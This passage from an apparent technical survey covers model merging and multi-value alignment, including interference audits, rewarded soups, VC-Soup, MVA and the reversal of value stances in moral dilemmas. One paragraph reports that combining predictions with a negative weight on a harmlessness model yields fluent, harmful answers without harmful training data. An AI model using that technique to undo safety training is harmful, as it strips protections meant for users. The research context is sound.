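Other researchers look for interference in a merged model's features, the numbers that pass between its layers. *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) presents evidence that these features are nearly additive, so those of a model with two task vectors can be approximated from those of models with one each. In *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (August 2026), Zhu examined the difference between this approximation and the merged model's actual features.

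The method runs the same prompt through four models: the base, the base with task vector A, the base with task vector B, and the merge. If $h$ is the list of numbers entering a layer, the *cross-term* is the four-way difference

$$I_{\text{cross}} = h^{AB} - h^{A} - h^{B} + h^{0}$$

The cross-term is the difference between the merged model's state and the state predicted by adding the two tasks' separate effects to the base model. For example, a model might multiply its input by one weight and then by another, both equal to 1. Training on task A raises the first weight to 1.2, and training on task B raises the second to 1.3. For an input of 1, the base model outputs 1, the task A model 1.2, the task B model 1.3, and the merged model, which has both changes, 1.56. Adding the separate effects of 0.2 and 0.3 to the base output predicts 1.5, so the cross-term is 0.06.

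The cross-term and the variance can give very different results. If A moves a single weight from 1 to 1.02 and B moves it to 0.98, the output is 1 for the original model, 1.02 for A, 0.98 for B and 1 for the merged model. The cross-term is zero, even though merging has erased both changes.

Zhu trained adapters for mathematics, coding, instruction-following, safety, summarisation and translation on Qwen2.5-1.5B, training each one three times with different random seeds. The audit and its follow-ups tested 81 predictions, all fixed before the data existed, and the paper reports that many failed. Of the fourteen predictions in the original study, seven held, four failed and three held in part.

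The cross-term has a causal effect on the model's output. In the merge of the coding and safety adapters, subtracting it from the internal state removed about 19 percent of the non-additive part of the output on coding prompts, while equally large changes in unrelated directions made the output less additive. Erasing the cross-term in early layers had almost no effect because later layers rebuilt it nearly exactly.

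However, removing the cross-term did not repair collapsed models. Zhu produced the collapse by merging all six adapters at a scale of 1.5. The single-task models scored about 0.9 on coding, and the merged models scored 0.40, 0.19 and 0.67. Erasing the entire cross-term just before the output did not change any of the three scores.

That erasure acted only at the last position of the prompt, so the cross-term could have returned as the model generated its answer. Zhu therefore repeated the erasure at every position and every generation step. This left only the sum of the six adapters' separate effects, and coding scores were still only 0.25 to 0.39. In a second test, with three adapters on a 7-billion-parameter model at a scale of 2, erasure recovered at most 4 percent of the loss.

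Changing the scale did affect performance. On the larger model, raising it from 1 to 2 increased the drop in coding performance from 10.5 to 30.2 percent. Zhu concludes that the individual displacements cause the collapse and the cross-term only accompanies it. One result doesn't fit this conclusion neatly. Erasing a quarter of the cross-term at every position raised the coding score in all three runs, by 0.24, 0.10 and 0.01, but also moved the models further from the specialists' own answers. Zhu does not explain this pattern.

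### When the better merge shows more interference

Zhu also compared merging methods on the six adapters. One measure, the interference ratio, divides the non-additive part of the change in the model's next-word probabilities by the whole change. Another is the average distance between the merged model's internal states and those of the specialists:

| Method | Coding score | Interference ratio | Distance from specialists' states |
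|---|---|---|---|
| TIES | 0.84 | 0.93 | 26.7 |
| Trimming only | 0.73 | 0.77 | 31.2 |
| Task arithmetic | 0.42 | 0.64 | 38.1 |
| DARE | 0.18 | 0.68 | 44.7 |

TIES preserved coding best but had the highest measured interference. This mismatch didn't recur in the 7-billion-parameter model, where the interference ratio usually ranked the methods correctly but was nearly the same for all of them in the worst collapse. The distance between internal states ranked the methods correctly in the collapsed models of both sizes.

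Trimming without a vote on signs gave about three-quarters of TIES's advantage over task arithmetic, which again suggests that reducing the changes matters more than resolving sign conflicts. DARE's poor result is consistent with this, because DARE deletes 90 percent of the changes at random and multiplies the rest by ten, which makes a task vector about three times as long. DARE's performance also collapsed in Lee and colleagues' mathematics and coding merge.

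The interference ratio divides the non-additive part of the change in a model's output by the total change, so it can also fall because the total change grows. When Zhu put coding prompts inside an instruction template, the ratio for a two-adapter merge dropped about twentyfold. The non-additive part hardly shrank, but the total change became about 13 times larger. A developer who tested only templated prompts could wrongly conclude that the adapters barely affect each other.

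### Two meanings of "interference"

The two studies agree that large displacements cause collapse and that scaling them down prevents it. Neither finds that sign conflict or non-additivity explains which merges fail. They use "interference" differently. Lee and colleagues mean disagreement between task vectors before merging, and treat it as noise that merging adds. Zhu tests a measure of how task vectors interact after merging and finds that it doesn't track the damage.

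They also seem to disagree about how many models can be merged safely. Lee and colleagues merged eight specialists without harm, while Zhu's merge of six collapsed. Much of the difference comes from how the task vectors were scaled. With six specialists, the default in the October study adds 1/36 of the summed task vectors, while the audit added 1.5 times the sum, a multiple 54 times as large. "Harmless" in the October study also means only that the merged model is about as good as the base, so a merge that adds almost nothing will pass even if it has lost what the specialists learned.

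When Bhandari and colleagues trained a model on helpfulness and then harmlessness, the harmlessness training undid most of what the helpfulness training had achieved. The two hardly interacted, since the final helpful margin was within 0.005 of the sum of their separate effects. Additive damage like this counts as parameter interference, although a four-way difference would not detect it.

Neither study shows what merging does to values. Lee and colleagues tested capabilities and warn that merged models need separate safety evaluation. In Zhu's audit, the coding and safety adapters interacted about twice as strongly as the coding and mathematics adapters, but Zhu measured this on coding prompts and makes no claims about safety behaviour. If a merge of value-trained models performs badly, researchers should first try merging at a smaller scale and test each task vector alone at the strength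 used in the original merge, because one vector might cause the drop by itself, without any conflict between values.

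## Merging models trained on different values

When two value-trained models give opposite answers to the same question, no merged model can keep both. In the sibling story, suppose the log-odds of "tell" depend on a single weight and are +5 in an honesty model and −5 in an autonomy model. A merge that puts a share $\lambda$ on the honesty model has log-odds of $5(2\lambda-1)$, so an even merge outputs "tell" half the time and a merge at $\lambda = 0.7$ outputs it 88 percent of the time. Every such merge lies on the Pareto front, so avoidable losses from merging can appear only on other questions, where both values could be served well or only one is relevant.

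### Rewarded soups

The standard recipe comes from Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*. They start from one fine-tuned model, train a copy of it by reinforcement learning for each reward, and average the copies' weights:

$$\theta(\lambda) = \sum_i \lambda_i\theta_i, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0,\quad \sum_i\lambda_i = 1$$

The user chooses the $\lambda_i$ after training, so with two rewards, two training runs give a curve of trade-offs. The older method trains a new model on the weighted reward for each balance a user might want.

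Rame and colleagues hypothesise that a merged model scores at least the weighted average of the original models' scores on every reward, and that the merged models make up the Pareto front. They tested both hypotheses with LLaMA-7B, training adapters to summarise text with one reward for completeness and another for factual accuracy. They measured the area between each method's front and an ideal point, so smaller is better. On news articles, the area was 0.367 for merging and 0.340 for training on weighted rewards. On Reddit posts, it was 1.176 for merging and 1.186 for training on weighted rewards. Merging therefore did about as well as training on weighted rewards, which takes much more compute.

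Most of these rewards didn't conflict strongly. In several other language tests, for example, all the reward models judged whether an answer was adequate. The conflict was sharper in an image task that involved locating an object from a description, where training on small objects made the model worse at finding large ones. Evenly averaging the weights of specialists in small, medium and large objects only restored the starting model's performance. But a model trained on all three rewards together also performed close to the starting model, so merging wasn't the main obstacle.

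The two hypotheses can also come apart. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Merge and Guide*, give an example with two weights, $x$ and $y$, and the rewards

$$r_1 = -(x-1)^2-(y-1)^2, \qquad r_2 = -(x-3)^2-4(y+1)^2$$

| Model | $(x, y)$ | $r_1$ | $r_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on $r_1$ | (1, 1) | 0 | −20 |
| Trained on $r_2$ | (3, −1) | −8 | 0 |
| Even merge | (2, 0) | −2 | −5 |
| A point on the Pareto front | (1.6, −0.26) | −1.96 | −4.13 |
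| Best for equal weights | (2, −0.6) | −3.56 | −1.64 |

The even merge scores higher on both rewards than the average of the two original models' scores, as the first hypothesis requires. It still lies inside the front, because the fourth row scores higher on both. Plain averaging weights both models equally when setting $y$, even though the second reward depends four times as strongly on $y$ as the first does.

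Xie and colleagues' remedy, Bone Soup, trains each model on a mixture of the rewards. In the example, one model learns from 60 percent $r_1$ and 40 percent $r_2$, and the other from the reverse. Merging them equally gives (2, −0.58), almost exactly the best point. Bone Soup improves the merge by giving up some of the separation, since each model now trains on both rewards. In the MAESTRO experiments, Bone Soup also produced a better front than rewarded soups, but one shared model with the reward weights in its prompt beat both.

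### Combining predictions instead of weights

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* that merging models trained on different rewards is not guaranteed to give the best model for a weighted combination of those rewards. For the usual penalty on straying from the starting model, and for most related penalties, they construct cases where, for some weighting of the rewards, no weighted average of the single-reward models is optimal. The proof doesn't show how common such cases are in real models. They add that even when a good merge exists, the right merging weights may differ from the user's weights on the rewards.

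Merging can fail partly because different weights can compute the same function. An attention layer multiplies two sets of weights, $Q$ and $K$. If one model has $q = 2$ and $k = 3$, and another has $q = -2$ and $k = -3$, the product is 6 in both, but averaging the models sets both weights to zero, so the product is zero too. Copies of one base model are unlikely to differ this much, which is one reason rewarded soups work at all.

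Their alternative, multi-objective decoding, leaves the weights alone and combines the models' predictions. It follows from the formula for the best policy under the usual penalty. If model $i$ is optimal for reward $R_i$, then $\pi_i \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{R_i/\beta}$, and multiplying the models' probabilities together gives

$$\prod_i \pi_i^{w_i} \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}\; e^{\sum_i w_iR_i/\beta}$$

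The right side is the best policy for the weighted reward. The identity holds for complete answers from perfectly trained models. Shi and colleagues approximate this by applying the rule one token at a time, always choosing the token with the highest product.

The product of the models' probabilities favours answers that every model considers reasonably likely. Suppose the honesty model gives 60 percent to telling the parents, 39 percent to helping the sibling tell them and 1 percent to silence, while the autonomy model gives 1 percent to telling, 39 percent to helping and 60 percent to silence. An equal-weight product gives helping 72 percent, although it is neither model's most probable answer. Averaging the probabilities would leave it at 39 percent. If the only answers are telling and silence, however, the product gives each 50 percent, as the merged weights do.

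With equal weights on helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, multi-objective decoding achieved a 12.8 percent higher overall reward than rewarded soups. The method did worse than a model trained directly on the weighted reward when balancing harmlessness against humour. Some of the loss from merging can therefore be avoided without retraining, but the method has to run one model per objective for every token. Storing these models as adapters on one base model uses less memory.

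Shi and colleagues also tried negative weights, which favour the opposite of what a model learned. With a weight of 5 on helpfulness and −4 on harmlessness, their method, which combines the models' predictions, gave fluent and very harmful answers, lowering the harmlessness score from −8.26 to −14.88. Merging the models' parameters with the same setting produced a model that repeated one word over and over. Someone with a harmlessness model can therefore get harmful behaviour from it without harmful training data, and combining predictions makes this easier than merging.

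### VC-Soup: filtering out disagreement before training

The methods so far accept each value's training data as given. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *VC-Soup*, argue that merged models clash largely because the preference pairs do. A pair labelled for helpfulness may favour an answer that the harmlessness objective would reject. They remove such pairs in four steps:

1. Train one reward model for each value.
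2. Use every reward model to score both answers in each pair. After putting the scores on a common scale, subtract the rejected answer's score from the preferred answer's score. The results form a list of gaps $g$, with one gap for each of the $n$ values.
3. Compute the pair's value consistency, which is the cosine between $g$ and a list of ones, and discard the pair if this is below a threshold $\tau$:
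$$\text{VC} = \frac{\sum_j g_j}{\sqrt{n}\,\|g\|}$$
4. Train a separate adapter with DPO on each value's remaining pairs, merge the adapters at many different weights, and keep the merges that no other merge beats on every value.

A pair with equal positive gaps scores 1. A pair whose preferred answer is better by 2 on helpfulness but worse by 1 on harmlessness scores 0.32. With two values, a threshold of 0.7 removes almost every pair on which the reward models disagree, because even a pair with a positive gap on one value and no gap on the other scores only 0.71. The filter also removes pairs on which both reward models score the human-preferred answer lower, some of which are labelling errors.

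Xu and colleagues applied this to HH-RLHF with Llama-2-7B. These are average reward-model scores on 200 test prompts:

| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | −0.269 | −0.518 |
| Helpfulness training, all pairs | 2.371 | −2.555 |
| Harmlessness training, all pairs | −1.619 | 1.115 |
| Merge of those two | 1.624 | −0.010 |
| Helpfulness training, filtered pairs | 2.095 | 0.116 |
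| Harmlessness training, filtered pairs | 1.248 | 0.710 |
| Merge of the filtered models (VC-Soup) | 2.199 | 0.568 |

Filtering the helpfulness data raised the harmlessness of the model trained on it from −2.555 to 0.116 before any merging, while keeping 90 percent of the gain in helpfulness. Training on fewer pairs can't explain this by itself, because a shorter run should leave harmlessness between −2.555 and the starting model's −0.518. The single filtered model also scored higher on both values than the merge of the two unfiltered models. Much of the conflict between the two values was therefore already in the preference pairs.

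Helpfulness and harmlessness may conflict in HH-RLHF even though the dataset has no opposed labels. When Xu and colleagues applied both reward models to the same pairs, the models disagreed on a large share of them. Some of the damage that helpfulness training does to harmlessness may therefore come from a conflict between the two objectives that isn't visible in the labels, because nobody judged the answers in the helpfulness data for harmlessness. The reward models may exaggerate this conflict, since one harmlessness model for this dataset scores refusals highly even when the question is innocent.

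The filter also adds information about the other value to each dataset. It keeps a helpfulness pair only if the harmlessness reward model scores the preferred answer favorably, so an adapter trained on the filtered helpfulness data is in effect partly trained on harmlessness too. A useful comparison would be a single adapter trained on both filtered sets. If it matched VC-Soup, separate training and merging would add little beyond the option of adjusting the balance between the values later.

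Xu and colleagues explain their result differently, arguing that filtering makes the models easier to merge because it leaves the adapters pointing in more similar directions and closer together in weight space, which lowers the limit on the loss from averaging. The adapters did move closer together in every layer, but filtering also shrinks the training sets, and the smaller number of training steps would shorten the distance on its own.

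The table gives little sign that the unfiltered models were hard to merge. If merging only interpolated linearly between their scores, a merge that scored 1.624 for helpfulness would score about −1.87 for harmlessness. The actual score was much better, at −0.010. VC-Soup's higher scores probably come more from improvements in the models being merged than from improvements in how well they merge.

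VC-Soup also held up with honesty as a third value:

| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty training only | 1.457 | −0.851 | 3.797 |
| Rewarded soups | 1.277 | −1.381 | 0.678 |
| Joint training on a weighted DPO loss | 1.776 | 0.455 | 2.038 |
| VC-Soup | 2.617 | 0.106 | 4.439 |

Joint training beat rewarded soups on all three values, so keeping the weights separate until the end was a disadvantage when the data was unfiltered. VC-Soup scored higher than joint training on two values and lower on harmlessness. On honesty, it even beat the model trained only on honesty. VC-Soup's answers also beat every baseline's in the two-value experiments, with GPT-4 as the judge.

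The drawback of filtering is that it removes the questions where values truly disagree. Any pair that sets "tell" against "keep the secret" has gaps of opposite sign, so a threshold of 0.7 discards it from both datasets. Neither adapter then learns anything direct about the dispute, so changing the merging weights has little effect on it. The fronts in the experiment became shorter as the threshold rose, so users had a narrower range of balances to choose from, although offering that range is the purpose of a steerable model. Writing new answers that satisfy both values, as in *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality*, keeps the prompts in the training data but also avoids choosing between the values.

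### Should value vectors be alike or unrelated?

VC-Soup makes the value vectors more alike. An earlier method with the same lead researcher tries to make them unrelated. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Value Alignment for LLMs via Value Decorrelation and Extrapolation*, blame interference on statistical dependence between value vectors, the task vectors from training on one value each. Their method, MVA, trains the values in turn. The first value uses ordinary DPO, and each later one minimises

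$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta_i) + \alpha\sum_{j<i}\text{HSIC}(\theta_i,\theta_j)$$

The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) measures the dependence between two sets of numbers. It is near zero when they are unrelated, and it can detect curved relationships as well as straight ones. MVA then adds the vectors, each multiplied by a weight between 0 and 1. The weights don't have to add up to 1, which the researchers call extrapolation.

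*When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the idea that unrelated task vectors merge well to the original work on task arithmetic, which associated low cosine similarity between task vectors with less interference. Several later methods deliberately make the vectors more perpendicular.

An ablation in the 2025 preprint of *Multi-Value Alignment* tests the two parts of MVA on HH-RLHF:

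| Decorrelation | Extrapolation | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | −0.427 | −0.334 |
| No | No | −0.140 | 0.098 |
| No | Yes | 0.663 | 0.331 |
| Yes | No | 1.560 | 0.519 |
| Yes | Yes | 1.660 | 0.606 |

On its own, each value vector worked about as well as an ordinary DPO vector, so the improvement after merging seems to come from reduced parameter interference. Extrapolation alone also helps a lot, because with two values it means the vectors can be added in full instead of averaged.

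Decorrelation may not deserve so much credit. The plain merge in this table barely improves on the base model's helpfulness. In the later VC-Soup experiments, which used the same base model, dataset, adapter rank and learning rate, a plain merge raised helpfulness from −0.269 to 1.624. The test prompts and merging weights may have differed, but a comparison against a baseline that varies this much is weak. The strength of the penalty also hardly mattered, since the fronts for $\alpha$ of 1, 10 and 50 were close together.

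The paper's theory for the penalty measures interference between two values by the average dot product of their gradients and treats a large average as harmful, but a large positive dot product means the gradients agree. HSIC doesn't distinguish agreement from opposition either, because with the kernel MVA uses, a vector is exactly as dependent on its opposite as on itself. The penalty therefore discourages useful agreement as much as opposition. In the three-value comparison, VC-Soup, whose vectors agree more, beat MVA on helpfulness (2.617 to 2.106), harmlessness (0.106 to −0.018) and honesty (4.439 to 0.159). The data also differed, so the result doesn't prove that similar vectors are better, but it clearly shows that vectors don't have to be unrelated to merge well.

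*Disentangling Consensus and Value-Specific Representations for Controllable Pluralistic Value Alignment of LLMs*, an ICML 2026 paper, offers a way to reconcile the two approaches. Real value data mix several correlated values, so adapters trained for different values are very similar, and strengthening one value can also change the others. The paper's method, DisAlign, first extracts what the adapters share, then splits the rest into separate directions for each value. On three datasets, it controlled individual values more accurately than the baselines did.

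Suppose one value's vector is $(3, 1)$ and another's is $(3, -1)$. Their cosine is high, at 0.8, because they share the part $(3, 0)$, perhaps a habit of answering politely and in the right format. Their value-specific parts, $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$, are exact opposites. Making the whole vectors perpendicular would damage the harmless shared part, and scaling up the whole first vector would strengthen the shared habit along with the value. A developer who has separated the parts can keep the shared one and adjust only the value-specific one.

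Kim and Lee use the preference data to decide which changes to keep when they merge their adapters for honesty, helpfulness and other values. For each value, they compute the direction in which a small change to the base model would make preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones:

$$p_v \propto \nabla\log\pi_{\text{base}}(y^+|x) - \nabla\log\pi_{\text{base}}(y^-|x)$$

They give more weight to the parts of each adapter that line up with this direction, and use it when adapters disagree about a weight's sign. The direction is more informative than the size of a change, which may reflect style or formatting. But it can't resolve a real conflict between values. On the sibling question, the honesty and autonomy directions are exact opposites, so someone still has to decide which value to prioritize.

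### Twelve thousand dilemmas

Helpfulness and harmlessness agree on many questions, so merging models trained on them is a mild test. *Geometry of Values*, the source of the sibling story, tests values in direct conflict. Agarwal and Choudhury had GPT-4o write 12,000 two-option dilemmas, 4,000 for each pairing of honesty, justice and autonomy. They then translated the dilemmas into Hindi, Spanish, Arabic and Chinese. The stories cover 20 settings, from families to workplaces. Another model checked the stories and suggested edits to 4,055 of them, including some where an option didn't fit its assigned value. A separate test set contains 60 dilemmas written by people.

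The study first tested how well a prompt can control GPT-5-mini, which ran with low reasoning effort. Without instructions, the model chose honesty over justice in 57 to 65 percent of dilemmas, depending on the language. It chose justice over autonomy in 68 to 74 percent and honesty over autonomy in 70 to 73 percent. Agarwal and Choudhury then told it always to put one value above the other. These are the percentages of answers that obeyed:

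| Instruction | English | Hindi | Spanish | Arabic | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty over justice | 85.8 | 61.8 | 88.0 | 79.8 | 92.2 |
| Justice over honesty | 72.8 | 57.0 | 70.0 | 72.2 | 91.8 |
| Justice over autonomy | 98.8 | 95.5 | 99.2 | 99.5 | 99.8 |
| Autonomy over justice | 99.2 | 88.2 | 99.5 | 99.8 | 97.2 |
| Autonomy over honesty | 98.0 | 75.0 | 98.8 | 94.2 | 97.0 |
| Honesty over autonomy | 95.0 | 90.2 | 93.5 | 92.5 | 96.5 |

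In English, an instruction to put autonomy first raised the share of answers favouring autonomy over honesty from 30 to 98 percent. The model could therefore favour either value without a change to its weights, and these are the two values paired in the sibling question. Prompting worked much less well for honesty and justice. In Hindi, the instruction to favour honesty slightly lowered the share of honest choices, from 64.5 to 61.8 percent.

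Agarwal and Choudhury conclude that robust changes need fine-tuning, not just prompting. They trained Llama-3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, using a separate adapter for each stance. Before training, these models mostly picked whichever option came first. Afterwards, they chose the intended option in more than 98 percent of the generated test dilemmas and more than 90 percent of the human-written ones.

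The comparison favours fine-tuning, though, because the adapters were trained on 3,200 dilemmas from the same generator and could learn how it tends to write an honest option or a just one. GPT-5-mini was given only the names of the values. When a story doesn't make clear which option counts as just, the training examples help much more than a single sentence naming the values. On the two pairings that involve autonomy, GPT-5-mini followed its instructions more than 90 percent of the time in 18 of the 20 cases. Training a small Llama model on both stances, with the stance stated in each prompt, would show whether separate adapters add anything.

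### Reversing a ranking

If a stance corresponds to a direction in weight space, moving the opposite way should reverse the stance. Agarwal and Choudhury tried subtracting the whole task vector of a model trained to put one value first. The resulting model produced garbage, much as merging with negative weights did in Shi and colleagues' experiment. Training had also taught the model to stop favouring the first option and to reply in the required form, and subtracting the task vector reversed those changes too.

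Their solution separates the two lessons. To reverse a stance $S_1$, such as honesty over justice, they need two more models, trained on opposite stances $S_2$ and $\tilde S_2$, such as justice over autonomy and autonomy over justice:

1. Average the two opposed task vectors, which leaves the part they share:
$$\Delta_{\text{instr}} = \tfrac12(\Delta_{S_2}+\Delta_{\tilde S_2})$$
2. Remove from $\Delta_{S_1}$ everything that points along $\Delta_{\text{instr}}$. The remainder is the preference vector, $\Delta_{\text{pref}}$.
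3. Add the shared part to the base model and subtract the preference:
$$\theta = \theta_0 + \gamma_1\Delta_{\text{instr}} - \gamma_2\Delta_{\text{pref}}$$

They choose $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ by testing many combinations on 400 held-out dilemmas.

Suppose a model has three weights. The first controls the form of the answer, the second honesty against justice, and the third justice against autonomy. The task vector for honesty over justice is $(3, 1, 0)$, and the two vectors with opposite stances on justice against autonomy are $(3, 0, 1)$ and $(3, 0, -1)$. Subtracting the first vector gives $(-3, -1, 0)$, which has the intended stance but the wrong form. The average of the opposed pair is $(3, 0, 0)$, and removing it from the first vector leaves $(0, 1, 0)$. Adding the average and subtracting this remainder, each with a multiplier of 1, gives $(3, -1, 0)$, which keeps the form and reverses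 the stance.

In the 3-billion-parameter model, reversal kept at least 97 percent of the accuracy of direct fine-tuning, except for honesty and justice in Hindi, where it kept 85 percent. In the smaller model, it kept at least 93 percent for justice and autonomy, and at least 80 percent for the other pairings. Keeping 80 percent of a 98 percent accuracy means being right about 78 percent of the time. Since guessing is right half the time, that is only around 60 percent of the way from guessing to full fine-tuning. Performance on the human-written dilemmas was similar.

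Agarwal and Choudhury average the opposed pair to obtain a vector with no stance, because the stances cancel and the shared skill remains. An ordinary, even merge of two communities' models should have the same effect on questions where the communities want opposite answers, leaving a model that answers fluently but represents neither community. An even split between the answers also gives the lowest loss on evenly opposed labels, so the cancellation is not evidence that merging has damaged the model. A method such as TIES, which resolves sign conflicts, would only choose one side.

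Reversal also weakens the case for a separate module per stance. Adding a preference vector gives one ranking of two values, and subtracting it gives the opposite, so a developer can store one vector per pair and let the user choose whether to add or subtract it. Ten values have 45 pairs and about 3.6 million complete rankings. The 45 vectors could cover those rankings only if several vectors still worked when combined.

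### Why the rankings don't chain

Agarwal and Choudhury tested the simplest case of combining preferences. A model that ranks honesty above justice and justice above autonomy should also rank honesty above autonomy. They tried a wide range of multipliers to combine the vectors for the first two preferences into the third, but the resulting models did little better than guessing. The vectors were nearly perpendicular, with angles of more than 80 degrees between them.

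Chaining would work if each value had its own direction in weight space and each stance were the difference between two of them. Call the directions $h$, $j$ and $a$. Then

$$(h-j)+(j-a) = h-a$$

and the middle value drops out. If the three directions were perpendicular and equally long, the angle between $h-j$ and $j-a$ would be 120 degrees. The vectors for honesty over justice, justice over autonomy and autonomy over honesty, the three stances in the dataset, would also add up to zero. Three nearly perpendicular vectors can't do that. So the angles rule out this simple geometry, at least for the vectors that training actually produced.

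MVA treats low similarity as a good sign because it assumes this means that values don't interfere. Here, low similarity accompanies a failure, because the stances share nothing that could carry over from one to another. This may be because each adapter learned only what its own dilemmas required. A model can do well on dilemmas between honesty and justice by recognising the honest option, without representing justice at all. Adapters trained on separate facts failed to combine in much the same way.

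Noise could also have hidden a common structure, since separate training runs pick up many accidental changes, which are almost always perpendicular to each other in a large model. Agarwal and Choudhury trained each DPO model with three random seeds. If two runs on the same stance also produced vectors about 80 degrees apart, the angle between different stances would be weak evidence of how the model represents values. The failed chaining would still hold, because it is based on the models' answers rather than the angles.
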